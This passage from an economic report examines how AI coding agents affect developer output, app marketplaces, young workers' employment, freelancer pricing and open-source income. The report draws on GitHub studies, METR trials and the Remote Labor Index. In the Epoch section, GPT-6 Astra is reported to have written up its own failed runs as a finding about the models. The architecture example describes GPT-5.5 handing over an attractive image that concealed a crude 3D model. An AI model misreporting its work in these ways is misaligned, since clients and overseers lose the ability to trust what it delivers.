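Anthropic's records show whether people finished a task with Claude Code, but not whether anybody was still using the program a month later. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the code further. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured how their output changed after they took up AI tools. Commits rose by about 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by about 50%, and releases by about 30%. (A release is a numbered version of a program that its makers publish for others to use.)

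### From lines of code to releases

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched as Copilot in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task unattended and produce a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study using public GitHub records and Microsoft's private data on who used Copilot. They matched each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of the tools and who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. From these candidates, they chose the one with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They went back a year because many developers in the adopter's own year were probably using AI without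 leaving any public trace. They then divided each person's weekly output by their average before adoption and subtracted the match's change from the adopter's.

The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column shows the same calculation for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded | Docker |
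|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% | 12% |

The combined column adds the three effects. Its last row includes nothing for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves, and the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution to releases.

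These are averages of individual percentages, so they describe the typical adopter better than the total amount of code. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. The larger rise among the least active is encouraging for people who program occasionally, though some developers who rarely commit in public may be professionals whose main work is private. Releases did not rise among the tenth of developers who already had the most releases.

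The 30% release figure is also a rough measure of finished products. For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release. A developer who contributes to 26% more projects will therefore have a higher count even if each project publishes as often as before. The figure also leaves out anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who published their first program with an agent's help. This removes all but 2,800 of the 17,346 people who took up Claude Code. The study also excludes tools aimed mainly at non-programmers, such as Lovable and Replit, so the figure doesn't cover people who build with those.

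### How much of the increase the tools caused

People often take up a new tool when they are starting a new project, and their output would have risen anyway. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker and on GitHub Pro, a paid account without AI features. In both cases, there was a burst of activity that faded within about five weeks. The estimated long-run effect on commits was 23% for Docker and small enough to be due to chance for GitHub Pro. Even if the whole Docker effect is bias, correcting for it still leaves supervised agents raising commits by about 86%.

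After the same subtraction, the effect of supervised agents on releases falls from 20% to 8%, and the effect of autocomplete disappears. The subtraction probably removes too much, since Docker may make developers more productive, and some of the people who took it up in 2025 were presumably using AI as well. But for developers who were already publishing releases, the true figure could easily be well below 30%. Releases rose 29% among people who took up Claude Code and hardly at all among those who took up Codex, and the researchers can't tell whether the tools or their users caused the difference.

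The evidence for a real effect on coding is stronger. Adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, and the gains lasted for the full 30 weeks. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Earlier field experiments with autocomplete found gains of about 26%, not far from the 36% here.

### Why the gain shrinks at each stage

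Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in six stages, shown as the rows of the table. At each stage after the first, people combine the previous stage's output with new work of their own, such as checking, testing or deciding what to include. How much of a gain carries over to the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between that output and the human work. Extra code can make up for too little checking if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 the two are complements, and extra code is of little use without extra checking. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements.

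The standard formula for combining two inputs in this way is

result = [w × code^ρ + (1 − w) × effort^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here w is the weight on code, and code and effort both equal 1 before AI arrives. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −0.75 ÷ 0.25, or −3. Suppose the weights are equal, so that w is 0.5, and human effort stays at 1:

- before AI: [0.5 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1
- twice as much code: [0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21
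- ten times as much code: [0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.26
- unlimited code: [0 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.26, the cube root of 2

Unlimited AI output therefore raises the result by only about 26%, and doubling the code raises it by 21%. These figures assume equal weights, which the researchers use to illustrate the limit. The weight that best fits their data is 0.75, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. The limit is even more sensitive to σ. With equal weights, unlimited code would double the result if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75.

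A release comes after five such stages, and each one reduces the gain. The table below applies the fitted values (a weight of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25) to each stage in turn. The third column starts from the 228% rise in lines of code that came with autocomplete, and the last column assumes unlimited code.

| Stage | Measured gain with autocomplete | Model, 228% more code | Model, unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
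| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

On these figures, autocomplete had already brought nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing could bring. Supervised agents exceeded the model's limits in the last column, raising commits by 109% against a limit of 32%, and releases by 20% against a limit of 9%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with the later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit applies only while people do all the work after the code is written, and it rises whenever a tool takes over some of it.

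The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the general idea. The researchers fitted it to the autocomplete figures alone. The Docker figures shrink similarly, from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, so part of the pattern may reflect how any busy period shows up in GitHub's counts. The researchers call the exercise suggestive and the model highly stylised.

The model also holds human effort fixed, but a small developer can move hours from one stage to another. A freelancer might spend half her time writing code and half checking and polishing it. If an agent writes all the code and she moves every saved hour to checking and polishing, her effort there rises from 1 to 2 and the formula gives [0.5 × 1/8]^(−1/3), or 2.52. Her output then rises by about 150% instead of 26%, but only if she spends the saved time on checking and polishing, which are often the duller parts of the job.

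Companies seem to have trouble shifting effort in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million recorded work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI tools made the firms' programmers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A solo developer avoids waiting for review but has no colleague to catch mistakes. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software. Solo developers can't shrink their teams, but they can shift their own time to those later tasks.

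### More applications, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted the new applications that appeared each month in four marketplaces and totaled the use each month's group got in its first three months. They left out applications from large platform owners such as Apple and Google, which often come preinstalled. For Apple's App Store, they counted ratings because Apple doesn't publish downloads.

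| Marketplace | New applications a month | Total early use of newcomers | Newcomers with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly stable | Under 10 ratings: 79%, rising to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 in mid-2026 | Roughly stable | 100 downloads or fewer: a small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 in mid-2026 | Falling, as it was before agents | Under 10 downloads: 18%, rising to 31% |

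The rise on Google Play followed a long decline from more than 120,000 a month in 2020. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, is an older site for desktop software, and the pace of new projects there did not increase.

The researchers offer two explanations for the flat usage. The new applications may be poor, because AI reduces the work of writing code but developers still have to test and polish a product and adapt it to what customers want. Or they may be good enough but hard to find, because search rankings, recommendations and people's attention don't grow with the number of applications. The data cover barely a year of agent use and can't distinguish between the two explanations. The applications of 2025 should gain users in their second and third years if discovery is the problem, but most won't if quality is.

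Lower build costs would produce many little-used applications even if developers were as skilled and careful as before. An application that will earn $100 in its lifetime isn't worth building for $800 but is worth building for $80. So when build costs fall, a large share of the new applications will have few users.

Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the new applications did not help people find ones that suited them better, since such applications would at least have reached a modest audience. The App Store counts don't quite support this. The share of new applications that got ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of new applications at least doubled. If the share has stayed near 14%, the number finding a small audience has risen by a third or more. Ten ratings is also a demanding test, because most users never rate anything. An application that all 40 members of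 a sailing club use every week could easily get fewer than ten.

For a developer who hopes to sell an application, the average number of users per application matters more than the total. If the total stays the same and the number of newcomers doubles, the average newcomer gets half as many users. Cheaper development makes an attempt less risky but also brings in more competitors.

Open-source software shows a similar gap between how much is made and how much is used. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found that the number of new packages on crates.io, the main library of Rust code, was growing by 19% a year before February 2025 and by 123% a year afterwards. For Python packages, growth rose from 1% to 23%. They also searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Photoshop and Notion, and found up to 575, a third of them created after February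 2025. Use is harder to measure, but installs through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, give a partial picture. There, the open-source AppFlowy had 2.4% as many yearly installs as Notion, the product it imitates. Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, had 54% as many as Postman, but it is older than ChatGPT.

An extreme case is the Craft suite, 12 open-source applications that aim to replace Photoshop, Word, Excel and other commercial programs. According to Malo and colleagues, its developers and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of Rust in 12 days in the autumn of 2026. In its own roadmaps, the project rates the typical application as about 50% ready for real work. Release files had more than four million downloads, though that includes automatic updates.

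### A trial in which AI made developers slower

METR, the group that publishes the time horizons, got a very different result from a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 jobs from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, most of which would take an hour or two. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each job. According to Fortune, the developers had an average of five years' experience and expected AI to speed them up. But they took 19% longer when they could use it (interval 2% to 39%).

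METR began a second experiment that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so both include the possibility of no effect.

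Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand, and one person finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Developers who ran an agent while working on something else also had trouble judging how long a task had taken.

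The trial and the GitHub study conflict less than they seem to, because the trial tested tools from early 2025 and models have improved quickly since. Malo and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The longest estimated horizon, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, slightly more than METR can measure reliably. Most agent adopters in the GitHub study started later in 2025 than the trial did, and their gains grew as the models improved.

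The studies also covered different kinds of developers. METR recruited people who knew large, mature projects well and could often make a change faster than they could explain it to a model. On GitHub, the typical adopter of agents made two or three commits a week, and the least active gained the most. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) seems to conflict with this, because it estimates that AI raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6% overall and that senior developers got most of the benefit. But a senior developer may rarely commit in public, so the least active people on GitHub aren't necessarily beginners.

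The biggest difference is that METR timed individual tasks, while Demirer and colleagues counted a week's output without knowing how many hours went into it. A hobbyist who enjoys working with an agent and spends four evenings a week on a project instead of two could double their commits without working any faster, though the extra output might still be a real gain for them. METR's random assignment also gives stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between people who chose AI and people who didn't, but the trial included only 16 developers.

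METR's later work suggests larger gains, but the evidence is weaker. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Developers in the original trial, which was running in March 2025, were slower with AI. METR suspects that the survey estimates are too high, partly because its own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

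METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same job of making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't estimate how either compares with working by hand.

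### One-person companies and private tools

Cheap coding should make it easier to run a software business alone, but there is little direct evidence that more people are doing so. Stack Overflow's survey found more people working alone in 2026, but that may be because different people answered. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Malo and colleagues count companies.

Business registrations are a poor substitute because they include cafés and cleaning firms and don't record whether the founder used AI. They also miss people who sell an application under their own name or through a firm they registered years ago. A useful count would have to link new firms to the software they sell and show how many earn an income without hiring anyone.

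In a small sample from Malo and colleagues, open-source alternatives to commercial products have a median of four contributors if they were created after agents arrived, and 167 if they are older than ChatGPT. The older projects have had years longer to recruit, so the gap doesn't show that people now prefer to work in tiny groups. But the low number of contributors suggests that many of the new projects would stop if one or two people lost interest.

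The measures in this section miss most private tools. If the choir treasurer keeps her payments page in a private repository, or never puts it on GitHub, it adds nothing to the counts of commits, releases or applications. Such work may be a large share of the total. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 showed that public records identified only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents. The others used them only on private projects.

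The figures are also misleading when people publish private tools. If the treasurer shares her page as a Chrome extension and nobody else installs it, it counts as another new extension with almost no users, although it does everything she wanted. A tool that saves one person five minutes a week can be worth building even if nobody else uses it. Private tools may also reduce the use of published ones, since someone who builds their own expense tracker has no reason to download one. Flat usage in the app stores is therefore poor evidence about software people make for themselves, though it is good evidence about software made for strangers.

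Surveys give some idea of what people build in private. Malo and colleagues report that 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey described the software they build in-house. The most common answers were small scripts (77%) and tools for their own team (63%). Only 19% said they were replacing a paid product. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Neither survey checked whether the tools worked or how long people kept using them.

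National accounts can't show how many more tools firms are building for themselves, because American statisticians value that software by what firms pay their developers. If the same staff build three times as many tools, the recorded value doesn't change. The share of software investment that firms build themselves fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, so firms haven't moved their spending away from bought software, but their staff could still have built more tools.

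## Effects on jobs and pay in software

If agents let the same staff build three times as many tools, an employer may want all of them and keep everyone, or it may want no more tools than before and keep a third of the staff. The outcome depends largely on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

### When cheaper software means more work

Suppose the labour in a typical project falls by a factor of k, and the price falls by the same factor because labour is the whole cost. With a price elasticity of demand of ε, buyers order k^ε times as many projects, and each takes 1/k as much labour, so

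new labour ÷ old labour = k^(ε − 1)

If agents halve the labour per project and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers order 2.8 times as many projects and total labour rises by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they order only 1.4 times as many and total labour falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, they order twice as many and total labour stays the same.

Labour is seldom the whole price, though. An agency's clients also pay for its rent, licences, salespeople and profit. If labour makes up a share s of the price and the other costs stay put, then

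new labour ÷ old labour = (1 − s + s ÷ k)^(−ε) ÷ k

The table halves the labour per project again.

| Labour's share of the price | New price | Change in total labour at an elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity that keeps labour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of the old one | +41% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 63% | +1% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 75% | −23% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 88% | −39% | 5.2 |

When labour makes up half of a project's price, halving the labour cost lowers the price by only a quarter, which brings in far fewer new buyers. Larger labour savings require an even higher elasticity of demand to keep total hours of work the same. If agents cut the labour tenfold, the price of such a project falls by 45%, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.9. A firm that keeps its price the same and takes the saving as profit attracts no new buyers.

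Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for software projects. The estimates near 1 from OpenRouter's data are for tokens, which are a different market. Flat use of new applications suggests that demand for software made for strangers isn't very elastic, but firms may have a long list of internal tools they could never afford. The formula also counts hours regardless of who works them, so it includes the time a choir treasurer spends building her own payments page, which adds to the amount of software but earns no programmer anything.

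### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed employment figures come from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Using these figures, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025) tracked employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of the work generative AI could affect. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed.

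The newest figures run to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put young people's employment in highly exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The original 13% came from a different calculation, so the gap grew by four points, not six.)

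From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of this age group fell 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew 10% in the other three. The 19% gap comes from the ratio of these changes (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A little over half of it is therefore an actual fall in employment, and the rest is due to growth in the less exposed occupations.

Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than everyone else. Total employment in the ADP sample, which GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) puts at 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, rose about 6% over the period. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no gap like the one for the young. The pattern is the same in software, where employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, according to *The Capability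 Transfer* (2026).

Employment among young people seems to have fallen because firms hired fewer of them, without dismissing more. A junior developer who already has a job is therefore less affected than a graduate looking for one. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young people where the work depends on knowledge that can be learned from books, and rose among older people where it depends on practice. This fits with the higher success rates of Claude Code users who know their subject.

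AI has hardly affected base pay so far. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a good part of pay at many software companies, so total pay there could still have fallen.

It is unclear how far these results apply beyond ADP's customers, because the gaps in the ADP sample are larger than those in national surveys. Most of that difference comes from education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for software. The gaps also shrink when the researchers account for education levels, and the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's total hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up. The researchers call the patterns descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

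*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Young people moved from outside work into the most exposed fifth of occupations at a rate of about 2.7% a month. Relative to 30- to 49-year-olds, that rate changed by 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4 points. These figures are consistent with hiring having fallen by a quarter or not at all, and the survey is probably too small to distinguish between the two.

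Other American studies have conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists one by Johnston and Makridis, with data through 2024, in which sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs. Another, by Tucker, found that exposed industries hired fewer people early in their careers right after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain.

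In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study found no effect on their earnings or hours, and its confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 1%.

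The Danish and American results can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly measured what happened to people who had jobs, while the American losses fall on people whom firms didn't hire. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. A 3% time saving gives an employer little reason to change anything.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

There were reasons other than AI for software hiring to fall after 2022. Indeed's index of American software job advertisements more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, and it was already dropping when ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025 it was about a third below its pre-pandemic level. A company that had hired two years' worth of developers in one year would have had reason to stop hiring juniors even without AI.

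At the same time, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% in July 2023, which made it harder for software start-ups to fund themselves with investors' money. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills.

The third explanation is an American tax rule, which hit small firms hardest. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once, and could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first year. A firm that spent all of its $1 million revenue on developers made no profit but had a taxable profit of $900,000, on which it owed $189,000 at the 21% rate. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

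Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap between more and less exposed young workers remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to rising interest rates and to remote work. It kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. By November 2022, exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a pandemic boom doesn't fully explain the later fall.

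*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues the opposite, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that some of the divergence appeared before generative AI was widely used.

These tests are less useful for software than for other work. Leaving out computer occupations shows that over-hiring of programmers can't explain the changes in other exposed jobs, but it doesn't show how much of the 20% fall among young developers comes from over-hiring. The tax rule can be checked only roughly. If it had been the main cause, firms should have gone back to hiring juniors after July 2025. Instead, the general gap grew by four points in the following 11 months. But that gap covers every exposed occupation, and the separate figure for developers stops in September 2025. For software, the safest reading is that AI added to a slump that had already begun.

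### Freelancers as sellers and buyers

Payroll records leave out freelancers, but studies of online marketplaces cover some of them. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts on a large freelancing platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell 21% relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators came out.

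*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025), a study of over three million job posts, found more mixed effects. Demand for skills that a chatbot can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest drop in jobs of one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew 24%, and demand for people who build chatbots almost tripled. Clients wanted fewer novices, even in the areas that grew.

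Both studies cover the period when clients used chatbots and still had to paste the code into place themselves. They also count posts on a platform, and a client who finds a good freelancer there may stop posting. Since then, work may have moved further toward specialists, or agents may have taken some of the specialist work too.

In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task they or their team used to give to a contractor or coworker. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was analysing data (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and keeping records (5.3%). The answers don't separate contractors from coworkers, and a contractor can lose a task without losing the contract.

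A freelancer can earn less per hour even when lower prices bring in many more clients. Suppose she builds a shop's website in 40 hours for $2,000, after spending four unpaid hours finding the client and agreeing what to build. She earns about $45 an hour. If an agent cuts the building time to 12 hours and she passes on the whole saving by charging $600, she earns $37.50 an hour, because she still spends four unpaid hours on each client. To keep earning about $45 an hour, she has to charge about $727, and she needs 2.75 times as many clients to fill the same working week.

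A freelance web developer now competes with her own clients, who can build websites with an AI agent. If a shop owner spends ten hours on a site, values that time at $20 an hour and pays $20 in model fees, the total cost is $220. Hiring the freelancer costs $507 more. That can be worth paying if the site takes payments or stores addresses, where a beginner's mistake is expensive, but it probably isn't for a page with opening hours.

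Checking and repairing software that owners build for themselves is the obvious new line of work for freelancers, but the jobs are small. A two-hour check at $50 an hour brings in $100, or about $33 an hour if winning the job takes an unpaid hour. The work pays properly only if clients return or find the freelancer on their own. We don't yet have a good count of how many freelancers have moved into it.

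Freelancers and small agencies save money when they use AI for work they used to buy. A solo developer who used to pay an illustrator, a translator and a copywriter to launch an application can now have a model do some of that work. The people she would have hired, often freelancers themselves, lose those commissions.

### How much freelance work an agent can finish

The Remote Labor Index measures this directly. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, including software, architecture, data analysis, game development and video. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the professionals' work totalled over 6,000 hours and more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $583 a project. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the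 result with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

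Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July round gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. A freelancer's client can create the same setup, so the higher rate is more realistic.

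Whether a client should try an agent first depends on its fee as well as its success rate. In July the budget for Fable 5 was at most $150 a project. Suppose the client pays that much, spends an hour, worth $23, inspecting the result, and hires a freelancer for $583 if the agent fails. At a 15.8% success rate the expected cost is $150 + $23 + 0.842 × $583, or about $664, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3% it is about $515, a saving of 12%. On these assumptions, trying the agent first saves money above a success rate of about 30%, which the best models passed some time between July and November. The saving is still small because the client pays a freelancer for the other 59% of projects and can't tell beforehand which those will be.

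The length of a freelance project doesn't help predict whether an AI agent can complete it, so freelancers can't protect themselves by taking only big projects. On METR's programming tasks, agents fail more often as tasks get longer, but on the freelance projects, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed. In minutes, agents finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music or playtesting a game.

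Checking an AI agent's work is harder than it looks. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surfaces. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on four older models. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% and 18.8% of the projects, while humans passed 6.3% and 8.3%. A client who has one agent check another's work will probably accept much work that a careful person would send back.

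### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the output with the checklist they would use for an employee, and only a score of 100% would mean the task could be handed over to a model.

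Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the checklist on average. Every result would have been sent back for changes if a colleague had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then wrote up the missing answers as a finding about the models. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean two thirds of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier items. In the November round, Hong (2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard, as reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

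Some of that result comes from how the test is designed. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once a model masters them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

The two tests can also differ because their requirements differ. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets a brief containing everything it needs and has to match the work one professional delivered. At Epoch, it has to find the context itself and meet every requirement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks on benchmarks like the Remote Labor Index are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean a whole profession had been automated. This is somewhat reassuring for employees, but less so for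 freelancers, because most of them sell self-contained work with a clear deliverable.

The variation between attempts is another reason to keep a person involved. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2, now an old model, the same task 20 times. The task came from a 2016 competition in which statisticians wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets. Three of the model's scripts failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middling human teams, and none matched the best. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, which anyone who looked at the output would have caught, but another was wrong by about three standard deviations, which a client without statistical training could easily have missed.

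### Income from open-source and small paid software

Many open-source authors give their software away and earn money from the attention it brings. People who read the documentation may buy an add-on, hire the author or offer them a job. But when a coding agent installs the software, its user doesn't visit the documentation site.

The creator of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, reported in January 2026 that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that traffic to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and models what would happen if such cases became widespread.

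In their model, a developer pays to write a program, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether to pay more to publish and maintain it. The return depends on the number of users and the income from each. Agents make it cheaper to build new software on existing packages, which encourages developers to write more. They also reduce income, because if a share v of users reach the program through an agent, the developer earns only from the remaining 1 − v.

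Agents reduce package authors' income much more than their development costs. When 70% of use goes through agents, development costs fall by only about 12% with the values Koren and colleagues prefer, because existing software accounts for a third of the inputs and human labour for the rest. Authors' income per user falls by 70%. With those values, their formulas give 70% fewer published packages, 74% fewer developers starting projects, and users about 36% worse off despite having better tools. To keep as many developers as before, income per user could fall by at most 11%. Each user who reaches a package through an agent would then have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or authors would have to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts.

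Koren and colleagues use rough inputs for their model. They take the figure for how easily users swap one package for another from a study of video games, and the figure for how easily users switch between using packages directly and through agents from experiments with earlier tools. The main version of the model also ties all income to direct users, although large companies buy over two thirds of open-source services. The model probably describes a project like Tailwind much better than it describes a hobbyist's package that never earned anything.

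The growth in new packages is a bigger problem for the model. In the short run, when only professional developers use agents, the model predicts that more people write programs but the same number publish them. But Malo and colleagues found that new Rust packages had grown 123% a year since February 2025. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model holds the cost of publishing fixed, while agents also write documentation and fix bugs. In the model, the number of published packages is proportional to income per user divided by the cost of publishing, so a 70% fall in that cost would cancel a 70% fall in income. But agents also add maintenance work. The maintainer of curl, a file-transfer program built into a huge number of devices, reported that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk that took volunteers hours to check.

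Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay software authors based on how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. The companies could measure this usage because their agents choose which packages to install, but they don't have to pay for free software.

Developers of small paid products instead face a limit on their prices. In the earlier example, a firm could run its own tool for $103 a month if an agent built it, or $252 if it was built by hand. A vendor with a ten-person client can therefore charge at most about $10 per user a month before the client is better off building its own, down from about $25. For a client with five users the ceiling is about $21, so small products for small clients are the safest.

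### What optimists and pessimists predict

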